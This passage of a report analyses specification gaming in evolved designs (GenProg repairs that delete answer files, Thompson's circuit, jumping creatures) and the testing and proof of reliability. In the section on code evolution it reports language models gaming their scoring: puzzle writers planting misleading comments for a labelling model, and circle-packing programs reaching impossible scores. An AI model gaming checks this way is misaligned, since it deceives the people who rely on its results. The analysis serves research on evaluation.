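Such a fix can open another loophole. Peter Krcah later evolved creatures to jump, and first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some were tall towers that stood still. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. The search produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Some of these creatures scored almost ten times as much as the real jumpers, and Krcah discovered why only when he watched them move.

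### A lens and a map that experts would reject

An earlier, non-evolutionary search had found two families of lens system designs that seemed likely to be optimal. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a design that scored twice as well. It met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. An optical engineer would know without being told that a lens has to be small enough to make and use. The anecdote does not record who noticed the problem or whether anyone added a limit on thickness.

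Marc Schoenauer's team used evolutionary search to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The fitness function was a standard one in geology, based on how well the waves lined up. The search found structures with very high scores, and the experimenters were delighted until an expert looked at the maps. They showed chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, which the expert said could not seem right to "anyone having even the smallest experience in seismic data". Lehman and colleagues don't report what the team changed afterwards.

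Neither design reflected knowledge that a specialist takes for granted. This knowledge is much easier to write down for the lens, where it is a single number for the maximum thickness, than for the rocks. Excluding implausible geology would require describing real rock layers in enough detail for a computer to score them.

### A sorting program that returned nothing

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. The user supplies a set of tests, and GenProg scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order.

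The test amounted to the condition

xᵢ ≤ xᵢ₊₁ for every pair of neighbours in the output

An empty list passes a test that only checks whether neighbouring numbers are in order, because it has no numbers to compare. A correct sorting program must also return the same numbers it received. The test writers knew this but didn't check for it. They were thinking of the mistakes a human programmer might make, and a programmer repairing a sorting routine would be unlikely to delete the data.

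In another GenProg experiment, the scoring code compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores. The researchers read the code and found that the programs were still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave every program a perfect score when the files were missing.

A third experiment limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses none. According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour. Later studies examined whether patches that pass better tests are correct.

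### Repairs made after the event

Every fix the collection describes was a human design decision, made after somebody had seen the bad result. Sims changed when the measurement started, and GenProg's users changed the score or restricted what a program could do. These fixes revise the representation, the simulator or the fitness function, which are three of the seven decisions behind any evolutionary design. The search could not have made them itself, because it could judge a result only by its score, and the empty list scored perfectly.

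It can take several attempts to get a fix right. Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying programs, wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant separately and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. The copying rate rose anyway, and Ofria made two further changes before he succeeded:

1. He found that he had used the same inputs in every test. Programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs, so they never looked too fast. He then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment.
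2. Programs then evolved that performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally tracked copying rates along each line of descent and deleted any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

William Punch and a group of physicists used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point, which is physically impossible but which the physicists' model did not rule out. After they corrected the model, the search found another physically impossible arrangement, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

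These fixes arguably took little work. Giving a creature time to settle is much easier than designing one that walks, and Sims's later searches produced many ways of moving. Lehman and colleagues also point out that the failures exposed bugs that would otherwise have stayed in the simulators. These are good reasons to use evolutionary search, but they don't show that it works without a designer, because the process is only semi-automatic if a person has to correct the score after a bad result.

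The fixes also depend on someone examining the design in a way that reveals the flaw. Krcah watched the creatures, the seismic team needed a specialist, and the GenProg researchers read code. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel with 26 anecdotes from AI more broadly, describes a case from 2002 in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an electronic circuit that would produce a steady 25 kilohertz signal. One circuit got an almost perfect score, and it took an oscilloscope to show that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and those waves happened to be stable during the two milliseconds that were scored.

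### Surprises that were improvements

Other anecdotes in the 2018 collection describe strange designs that turned out to be good. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers to drive small robots with two wheels and two light sensors towards a light. In a well-known hand-designed solution, described by Valentino Braitenberg, each sensor controls the speed of the wheel on the opposite side, so the robot keeps turning towards the light as it drives.

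Watson and Ficici wondered whether the search would find this solution. It often found others, including robots that reversed into the light and robots that reached it by spinning in uneven loops. The spinning looks inefficient, but it had several advantages:

- It still worked when the motors ran fast, whereas robots using Braitenberg's method could not correct their direction quickly enough.
- It coped better with small differences between individual robots.
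- The robots were less likely to get stuck in corners.

The spinning solution was also easier to find, because far more controller settings produce spinning than produce Braitenberg's delicate balance. If Watson and Ficici had rewarded robots for facing the light, it would have been harder to find. A rule that excludes absurd designs may therefore also exclude useful ones. This is the best argument in the collection for leaving human assumptions out.

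A surprisingly good score can come from a valid design or from an error in the scoring, and telling which requires a check. Babak Hodjat's team evolved a set of rules for selecting one of several input signals, and got a solution with fewer rules than they thought possible. They suspected a scoring error, but when they tested the solution on every possible input, it was always correct. It worked because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated the rules. Few engineering problems are small enough to test on every possible input.

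People who understand how a design works sometimes still disagree about whether it is valid. When Cully and his colleagues built a library of gaits for their six-legged robot, they expected every gait to involve at least one foot touching the ground. In simulation, the search found a gait in which the robot lay on its back and walked on its elbows, without using its feet. Lehman and colleagues list this as a valid solution, but Dharna and colleagues call it an exploit. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the gait's value depends on a purpose that the score did not include. It might be useful to a robot with damaged feet but not to one with a camera on its back. Lehman and colleagues also list Thompson's evolved circuit as a valid surprise, although it worked only on one chip at the temperature of one laboratory.

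### Wrong scores and harmful side effects

A design can also achieve its purpose but cause harm in the process. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, calls this a negative side effect and distinguishes it from reward hacking, in which a design scores well without achieving its purpose. Amodei and colleagues had proposed both categories for machine learning in 2016.

One example is a robot that cleans an office. If it earns points for every mess it removes, it may make new messes to clean up, which is reward hacking. If it cleans the office properly but knocks over an expensive vase, that is a side effect. To correct the score, a person has to describe the goal better, but preventing side effects also requires describing everything else the robot must leave intact.

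By these definitions, the brake, the falling creatures, the lens, the maps and the empty list are all reward hacking, since none achieved its purpose. The program that deleted the answer files comes closest to a side effect because it destroyed something outside itself, but it also failed to repair the code.

Side effects may not be rare in evolutionary design, even if few are reported. Lehman points out that experimenters usually build worlds with nothing in them to damage. A simulated robot typically drives around an enclosed space that contains only walls and the objects its task requires, such as a light switch, and it can't hurt itself. When researchers move a design to a real robot, they often make the real surroundings just as bare and supervise a single trial closely. These experiments therefore provide very little evidence of what evolved designs would do in an office or on a street.

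The clearest side effect in the 2026 sequel comes from reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error. Researchers trained a neural network to control hot plasma in a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor, by adjusting its magnetic coils. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. But it used coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use that controller again because they feared it would break the reactor. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it successfully.

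This controller achieved its goal, but it used coils that the physicists knew from experience to leave alone. The case shows a risk of running a search on a machine that can break. An evolutionary search given the same score would have been no more likely to avoid those coils, although the case is not evidence about evolution specifically.

Lehman discusses having people choose among candidates during the search, so that they can reject a harmful design even if nobody has written a rule against it. He notes that people get tired of this work, which limits how many designs they can judge. He also discusses penalising any change a design makes to its surroundings. He warns that even a perfect scoring rule would not be enough if the search took place in the real world, because a robot that loses points for breaking a vase may still have to break one before the search can learn to avoid doing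 so.

Lehman worked on both collections of anecdotes and the 2019 analysis, and Clune worked on both collections. The three works are therefore weaker evidence that these problems are widespread than works by three independent groups would be.

### Scoring failures in code evolution

Recent reports describe language models that produced programs with the same kind of fault, even though a model's training could in principle fill some of the gaps in a score. For example, the models used in code evolution may have learned in training that a sorted list should contain the original numbers.

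Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a 2024 system that evolves a varied collection of programming puzzles. One language model writes the puzzles, and a second labels the skills they require. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model added comments claiming that simple programs required advanced skills. The second model copied these claims into its labels, so the collection looked much more varied than it was. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

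*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports two failures in a search for better memory management. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has already read, and an eviction policy decides which of them to keep when memory is limited. In the first failure, two evolved policies kept every result. The researchers found this by inspecting which results the policies had kept. They then made the evaluator check that the number of results kept matched the memory budget, corrected both policies and tested them again.

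The second failure had the same effect, but the fault was in code the search was not supposed to change. The standard prompt had not told the language model which parts it should not change. The researchers discarded the program and reported an earlier one from the same run. They acknowledge that, with only one run, they could not tell whether the earlier program's result was reliable or lucky.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) report rates of such failures, not just anecdotes, in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*. Their system, Vesper, evolves programs that pack 26 circles into a unit square, and the score is the sum of the radii. A second language model can review each program and remove those that appear to exploit the scoring code. They compared two OpenAI models, with and without access to a database of earlier attempts, and ran each version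 twice.

| Model writing the programs | Database of earlier attempts | Programs flagged by the reviewer | Best score with the reviewer | Best score without the reviewer, leaving out scores above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

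Without the reviewer, the highest raw scores of the stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, exceeded ten billion. Such a score is impossible. The circles can't cover more than the whole square, which has an area of 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, so the most that 26 circles could reach, even with no gaps, is

26 × √(1 / (26π)) ≈ 2.88

The researchers therefore lost nothing by leaving out scores above 3. The best scores in the table don't support Ishibashi and colleagues' claim that the reviewer improved the stronger model's results. One version did equally well with and without the reviewer, and the other did worse with it. A simple rule based on geometry was enough to recover a good final result. It would not catch a program that let the circles overlap very slightly and scored 2.64, though a reviewer that reads the code might.

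Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit the scoring more often. The percentages count what the reviewer flagged, and the paper reports no human check of those verdicts. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini was the reviewer in every case, so it was judging its own programs when it produced the two zeros. It might have missed some faults, but the weaker model's scores stayed below the geometric limit even without a reviewer, which makes the zeros more believable. Two models on one problem are too few to establish a general link between a model's ability and how often it exploits a score.

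## Studies that take evolved designs apart

Krcah found out what was wrong with his jumping creatures by watching them, and the GenProg researchers found their broken repairs by reading code. Some evolved designs are much harder to inspect. In 1996, Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit that did its job almost perfectly, but he could not say how it worked. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* describes the search and his first attempt to take the circuit apart.

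### A circuit without a clock

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit a computer can quickly rewrite. The chip is a grid of 64 × 64 cells. Each cell takes signals from its four neighbours, combines them with a simple logical operation such as AND, and passes on either the result or one of the incoming signals. The search used only a corner of 10 × 10 cells. Configuring them took 1,800 bits, so there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible configurations, a number with 542 digits.

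The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer could do this easily by timing the signal with a clock or filtering it with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson provided none of these parts. The cells react within a few nanoseconds, while the signals repeat about 100,000 times more slowly, and many people thought the task could not be done.

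Each candidate ran on the real chip and received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An instrument added up the output voltage during each burst. The score was

F = |k₁S₁ − k₂S₁₀| / 10

where S₁ is the total for the 1 kilohertz bursts and S₁₀ the total for the 10 kilohertz bursts. Earlier experiments had failed because they checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, which gave no credit for small improvements. The constants k₁ and k₂ needed care too. Thompson set them so that a circuit that merely passed its input through to its output would score zero. When both were 1, tiny errors of measurement gave such circuits a positive score and the search got stuck on them.

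The search ran for 5,000 generations of 50 circuits. At five seconds per test, this took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. By generation 220 the best one mostly copied its input, and the last stray spikes in the output disappeared at around generation 4,100. Between those two points, the output took on shapes that Thompson says would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". Logic gates are small amplifiers, and designers follow rules that keep them fully on or fully off. The search had no such rules, so it could also use the states in between.

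### Unconnected cells that mattered

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output. Only about half of the circuit lay on these paths. A program then picked cells at random and froze each at 0 or 1. It released a cell only if freezing it made the circuit perform worse. Some effects were too small for the program to detect, so Thompson also watched an oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

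This left 32 cells, some of which had no path to the output. Freezing most of these caused only stray pulses or a short delay, but freezing one severely disrupted the circuit, even though no other part of the circuit used the result it computed. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. A wiring diagram, where an electronics reviewer would normally start, therefore left out part of how this circuit worked.

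Thompson argues that nobody could have designed such a circuit on paper, because the designer would have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. Engineers avoid this by designing in modules. He also thinks a human designer would have needed considerably more silicon for the same task. This claim is plausible, but he had no human design to compare with the evolved one, and he concedes that a genius might prove him wrong.

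### Dependence on temperature and position

The chip's temperature varied by about 10 °C during the search, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range but began to fail outside it. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output flickered for one of the two tones. The circuit had no clock, so it could keep time only through the physical properties of its components, which change with temperature.

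He also loaded the final population into a different part of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its score there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit was less fragile than short accounts suggest when they say it worked on only one chip at one temperature. Still, a manufacturer needs a design that works on every chip of its type. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, reports the same problem in other circuits evolved on FPGAs, which were sensitive to both temperature and the individual chip.

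### What the later analysis explained

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell then studied the circuit for months, according to Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, a review of the field. They measured its power consumption, led internal signals out of the chip, simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate components. They found that it works in three steps:

1. Each tone alternates between high and low voltage. Within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, most of the circuit settles into a fixed state.
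2. It stays in that state until the input drops. This takes half a millisecond for the lower tone and a tenth of that for the higher one.
3. Within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, the output takes the correct value for the length of the high phase that has just ended.

The circuit thus responds to the length of a period in which it appears to do nothing. Neither the simulation nor the rebuilt version reproduced this. Thompson and Layzell found a clue in one of the circuit's ancestors, the first circuit in the search to react to the tones at all. It oscillated after each high phase, at one of two frequencies depending on how long the phase had lasted. In the final circuit, one part still starts to oscillate differently after a long phase than after a short one, and the rest turns this difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie next to the wires that carry these signals and affect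 how long the signals take to travel.

The researchers understood the second half of this process well enough to simulate it, but they could not establish how the length of the phase changes the way the oscillation starts. Their best guess was unintended ("stray") capacitance, with some part of the chip slowly gaining or losing electric charge.

An engineer may be able to rule out a particular danger without understanding the whole design. An unusual circuit might run well for weeks and then suddenly misbehave, which a five-second test could not reveal. Although the explanation of this circuit was incomplete, it showed that every high phase resets the logic, so disturbances have little chance to build up. Thompson and Layzell therefore considered long-term faults highly unlikely.

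The effort of taking an evolved design apart is discouraging, though. Thompson says the search took none of his time while it ran, because he was busy with another project. Two specialists needed months to explain most of what the evolved design's 32 cells did.

### Circuits evolved on several chips

To reduce the fragility, Thompson tested candidates under varied conditions, much as Jakobi varied his robot simulations. Gordon and Bentley describe the follow-up, in which Thompson listed seven things that could affect a circuit: temperature, power supply, variations in manufacturing, packaging, electronic surroundings, the load on the output, and position on the chip. He then evolved the final population of the first experiment further on five chips, which he kept at the limits of the conditions he had specified. The circuits became fairly robust in four out of five cases.

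The extra testing need not slow the search, because the chips can run at the same time. But it requires more equipment, and somebody has to know which conditions matter and how far each may vary. The search will not protect a circuit against a condition that is missing from the list. Five chips also cover few of the possible combinations, since seven conditions with only two extreme values each would give 2⁷ = 128. Gordon and Bentley note that nothing guaranteed robustness throughout the specified range.

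Conventional designers get much of this robustness from their rules. They treat every gate as a perfect switch and allow it enough time to settle. If they follow these rules, the manufacturer guarantees that the chip will behave this way over a stated range of conditions. Thompson had dropped the rules to give the search more freedom, so he had to use testing to achieve the robustness that the guarantee would have covered.

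In a further experiment, Thompson and Layzell offered the search a 6 megahertz clock signal, which it could use or ignore, and again tested candidates under a range of conditions. The evolved circuit used the clock. Demanding robustness had made the circuit easier to simulate, and a standard digital simulator reproduced its behaviour exactly, which nobody had managed with the first circuit. Gordon and Bentley point out that nothing in the set-up had required a digital design. But the simulation showed many brief, irregular signals, and Thompson concluded that the circuit might still be outside the range of designs people would consider.

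In 2020, Garvie, Flascher and colleagues at Sussex and elsewhere returned to the problem in *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*. They evolved transistor circuits that steered a real robot towards a visual target, including one that was hidden from most of the arena. During the search, the circuits ran on a real chip that controlled a simulated robot. The researchers evolved some circuits to work in several areas of the chip, and report that a new method of analysis gave them insights into how the circuits operated.

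### The oscillator that was a radio

Layzell also worked on the supposed 25 kilohertz oscillator that turned out to amplify radio waves from nearby computers. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution*, describe a board of programmable switches that could connect ten transistors in almost any way. An ordinary oscillator keeps time with a capacitor, and Layzell wanted to do without one. The score was

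F = a + k (f_min / f_max) (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies in a two-millisecond test, and *k* a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket is largest when the frequency is exactly right. At 60 hertz or below, only *a* counted.

Layzell had added *a* to solve a bootstrapping problem. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so without *a* nearly every early candidate would have scored nothing. The addition was sensible and got the search started, but it also rewarded circuits that merely amplified noise or radio waves.

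These circuits used the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. The output voltage rose when somebody held a hand near the circuit, which supported this explanation.

Bird and Layzell found the genuine oscillators harder to explain than the radios, which had failed at the task. Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. When the researchers replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by up to 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected did not oscillate. Some of the circuits stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had relied on the oscilloscope that measured them and failed without it.

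They conclude that restricting the search makes circuits more transparent but gives up the possible advantages of unconventional designs. A radio receiver built from parts that nobody intended as sensors is a good example, but it is an advantage only when a radio is needed.

### How readable different designs are

How well a reviewer can understand an evolved design depends largely on the representation chosen before the search begins, because the reviewer can interpret the design only in terms of its parts.

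| Form of the design | What a reviewer can read directly | What is still hard to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted circuit on a chip | The wiring | Physical effects that the wiring does not show |
| Circuit of ideal logic gates | The output for any given input | Why the gates are arranged as they are |
| Neural network | The strength of each connection | What a single connection contributes to the behaviour |
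| State machine made of named modules | Each behaviour and the conditions for leaving it | What happens when many robots run it together |
| Source code | Every step of the calculation | Why it contains particular terms and numbers |

Evolved circuits of ideal logic gates can be clear enough for engineers to learn from. Gordon and Bentley describe how Miller and colleagues evolved circuits that add small binary numbers. In these circuits the researchers recognised the ripple adder, which adds one column at a time and carries to the next, as people do on paper. Engineers already knew this principle, but nobody had given it to the search. The circuits were tiny, however, and researchers have struggled to evolve even a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers.

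Some evolved neural networks are easier to understand than others. The Sussex team reduced its triangle-seeking robot to a simple rule about two patches of the camera image, partly because the robot used so little visual information. EvoStick's networks for robot swarms contain only 50 numbers, but no single number has a meaning such as "stop on black floor". Gordon and Bentley consider evolved circuits often easier to understand than neural networks, particularly when signals can flow in only one direction, but they cite no test of this with human readers.

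State machines like those made from the twelve swarm modules are easier to follow. A reviewer can see that a robot approaches its neighbours until it reaches a black floor and then stops. But the program describes only one robot, and the task depends on how the group behaves. The designers of the floor-marking robots could read their own state machines, but the real robots still got trapped in their own trails.

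### When code is readable but hard to justify

Readable code lets a reviewer notice that a program deletes its answer files, predict what it will do in an untested case, and change one line without starting a new search. It also makes a design's earlier versions easier to study. Thompson and Layzell had to load an old circuit onto a chip to see what it did, whereas Pelleriti and colleagues could compare successive versions of evolved programs line by line.

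Google's evolved rule for assigning jobs to computers is very easy to read. It gives each computer a score of −(c + m + m/c + c/m), where *c* and *m* are the fractions of the computer's free processor capacity and free memory that the job would take, and picks the computer with the highest score. If a job would take half of each on one computer, that computer scores −3. If the job would take 10% of the processor capacity and 20% of the memory on a second computer, the score is −(0.1 + 0.2 + 2 + 0.5) = −2.8, so the rule chooses the second computer even though the job would use its resources less evenly.

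A reviewer can check this by hand, but would find it harder to explain why an uneven fit should count this much against a fuller computer, or why all four terms have the same weight. An engineer who had written the rule might have derived it from a model of the data centre, or might have guessed. The evolved rule is justified by its good results in simulations of recent workloads and in measurements after installation. Those results are good evidence for similar workloads, but a reviewer cannot tell from the formula how different a workload would have to be before another rule did better.

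The learning algorithms that Real and colleagues evolved had a more serious form of this problem. Some lines of code worked only by coincidence, and a reader could follow the arithmetic in them without being able to tell that they would fail on other tasks.

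## What testing and formal proof can establish about an evolved design

An engineer who can't explain why an evolved design works can still test what it does. Engineers can also use formal verification to try to prove mathematically that the design meets a stated property for every input the property covers. Neither method depends on who or what produced the design, so both could in principle make up for a missing explanation.

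### How much testing a low failure rate needs

Suppose a design fails in a fraction *p* of independent trials. The probability that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is below 5%, a perfect record would be an unlikely fluke, so engineers can rule out that value of *p* with 95% confidence. The boundary is at

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for a small *p* the logarithm is close to −p. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore

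p ≈ 3 / n

Jakobi's maze controller turned the right way in all 60 of its runs on a real robot. If the runs were independent, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3/60, or 5%.

For a machine that runs continuously, testing is counted in hours instead of trials. A frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and the system is only one of many on board. Demonstrating that rate by the 3/n rule, however, takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

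In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli start from a stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. On average, a system that only just met it would run for 1.14 million years before failing, and even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by another route. They calculate what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after *t*₀ hours without a failure. The probability that the system survives another *t* hours is

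t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a design has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is only one in two. For even odds of a billion more hours without failure, an observer must first see it run for a billion hours without failing.

Faster tests help in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day, and that a computer can test in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.32 years of testing. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves little time. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) reports that cheap computers had by then made very long simulated tests feasible. It warns that the doubt is then about the test equipment and the program that decides whether each answer is right. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation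 in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists the effect of simulator accuracy on safety claims as an unsettled question in testing self-driving cars.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand runs on the same dry floor provide little evidence about performance on a wet one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) analyses the case where a failure changes the chance that the next run fails.

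*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software tested. A robot that changes its controller every hour by on-line evolution therefore never collects more than an hour of evidence for any version. Off-line evolution avoids this problem until someone corrects the score and reruns the search, which produces a new version that needs its own tests.

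### What else a conventional design offers

These limits apply equally to designs made by people. Aircraft makers cannot test a flight computer for 340,000 years, so engineers must also rely on other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini describe several kinds, some of which are available for an evolved design.

| Evidence | Why it adds confidence | Whether an evolved design can offer it |
|---|---|---|
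| Established methods and theory | Engineers know how such designs behave and how they fail | Only if the representation keeps the search within the theory, as ideal logic gates do |
| Small changes to a trusted design | Much of the old design's record still applies | Yes, if the search starts from that design and stays close to it |
| Simplicity | There are fewer places for a mistake to hide | Only if the score or the representation favours it |
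| Safety margins | The design can take more stress than it will meet | Yes, where engineers can identify the stress and build it into the score |
| Prototypes | Long trials expose flaws before production | Yes, if evolution has stopped |

Evolutionary search was first used to adjust a few dimensions of an existing turbine blade, so engineers could still rely on nearly all the evidence from earlier designs and established theory. They lose most of that evidence when a search starts from random shapes. Thompson's tone-detecting circuit is an extreme case, because it had no trusted predecessor and evolved without regard to the theory designers use to predict how logic gates behave.

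Littlewood and Strigini caution that test results count for less in software than in mechanical engineering. A bridge that holds 50 tonnes will also hold 40, but a program that handles the inputs 50 and 30 may fail at 40. Tests of hand-written software have the same limitation, so conventional design has its smallest advantage in software, which is also where evolved designs are easiest to install.

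A design method can also earn trust through its record. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

By Laplace's rule of succession, ten successes in ten tasks give an estimated 11/12 chance, or about 92%, that the next task will succeed. Automatic design can be tested on more tasks, because a computer can run an unchanged search on a hundred similar ones, while nobody can ask a team of engineers to design a hundred similar products just to measure their success rate. A perfect record on those hundred tasks would raise the estimate to about 99%. That is useful for a gardening robot but far too low for an aircraft, and it applies only if the next task resembles the earlier ones.

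Evolution can also produce several designs for one task with little extra work, so an engineer could run three together and use the majority output. The three would probably not fail independently, since they would share a simulator and a fitness function. If they did, and each failed once in a million uses, at least two would fail together about three times in a trillion uses. Butler and Finelli argue that it is unsafe to assume independence. They discuss an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

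### Why the winning score is too high

The score a search reports for its best design is usually too optimistic, even if every measurement is unbiased. Suppose a search compares 100 equally good designs and scores each by its average over 10 runs. Each run adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation *s*. Averaging reduces that standard deviation to *s*/√10, or about 0.32*s*.

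The search then picks the highest of 100 noisy averages. According to Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, the highest and lowest of 100 normally distributed numbers lie 5.015 standard deviations apart on average. By symmetry, the highest is half that distance, 2.51 standard deviations, above the mean. The winner therefore looks better than it is by about

2.51 × s / √10 ≈ 0.8s

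The search has gained nothing, because all the designs were equally good. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate.

Designs differ in quality, and the winner is usually better than average. If true quality varies as much as the measurement noise, half of the winner's measured lead over the average is luck. Luck inflates the lead less when candidates resemble one another, because they share some of it. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) gives an example for a system meant to improve a language model's instructions. With nine candidates, 100 test questions and no true improvement, the paper puts the typical apparent gain at 2.6 percentage points.

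Hu and Tang measured the inflation over complete searches in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026). A language model repeatedly wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and a program kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. Every round used the same questions. The final score exceeded the accuracy on 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the search used 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256.

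The loop still produced some real improvements, mostly in the first round. After that, only 4 to 39% of the new versions were better than the one they would replace. A designer who looked only at the score would have overestimated the progress in every case.

Selection also invalidates the 3/n rule, which holds only for trials that played no part in choosing the design. Suppose a search gives 60 trials to each of 1,000 controllers, all of which fail 5% of the time. Each has a 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, chance of passing all 60, so about 46 will do so by luck. An engineer who picks one of these and applies the rule will conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 5%. The engineer would conclude the same if every controller failed slightly more often, and would then be wrong.

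### What fresh tests can correct

Engineers can correct for lucky scores by stopping the search and testing the chosen design on new trials. The luck that helped it win doesn't carry over, so the new average is unbiased, though still noisy. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions, the bias in the reported gain disappeared, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points.

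Retesting a design during the search can show that its first score was too high. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a search over the software around a language model in which three accepted candidates scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323, but only 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again. In another search, one lucky score was so high that the next eight candidates failed to beat it. The researchers now measure each accepted design again before they compare it with a new one.

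However, *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) shows mathematically that scoring the parents again in every generation can make a simple search worse. An unlucky new score can make a good parent look bad, and a worse design then replaces it. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because that procedure repeats the measurement only once. Together, the results suggest that the right amount of retesting during a search depends on the search. A fresh test at the end is always worthwhile.

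The fresh trials also have to be kept out of the selection process. If a design fails them and the engineers return to the search until another one passes, they have used the trials for selection, and the results are inflated again.

More trials in the same simulator average out random noise, but they cannot correct the simulator's own error, because every trial repeats it. That error is often large for the winning design, as the experiments with walking robots showed.

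The final test of an evolved design has to use something that does not share the simulator's errors, such as the anechoic chamber in which engineers measured NASA's evolved antenna. Feldt's evolved aircraft brake scored well in simulation because large forces overflowed and were recorded as zero, and it would have kept exploiting that error in new simulated landings. After a million perfect ones, the 3/n rule would have put its failure rate below three in a million, yet a single landing on a real test rig could have exposed the fault.

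### Patches that pass every test

Automatic program repair shows how much this matters in practice, because researchers have later checked whether repairs, or patches, that passed their tests were correct. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches reported for three systems, including GenProg. Such a system is supposed to accept a patch only if the patched program gives the right output on every test.

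Most of the reported patches did not even pass the tests, because the software that evaluated them contained errors. Most of the patches the systems accepted were also wrong. Qi and colleagues found that the overwhelming majority amounted to a single change that deleted part of what the program did. Deleting a feature often removes the fault too, and the tests pass if none of them uses the feature.

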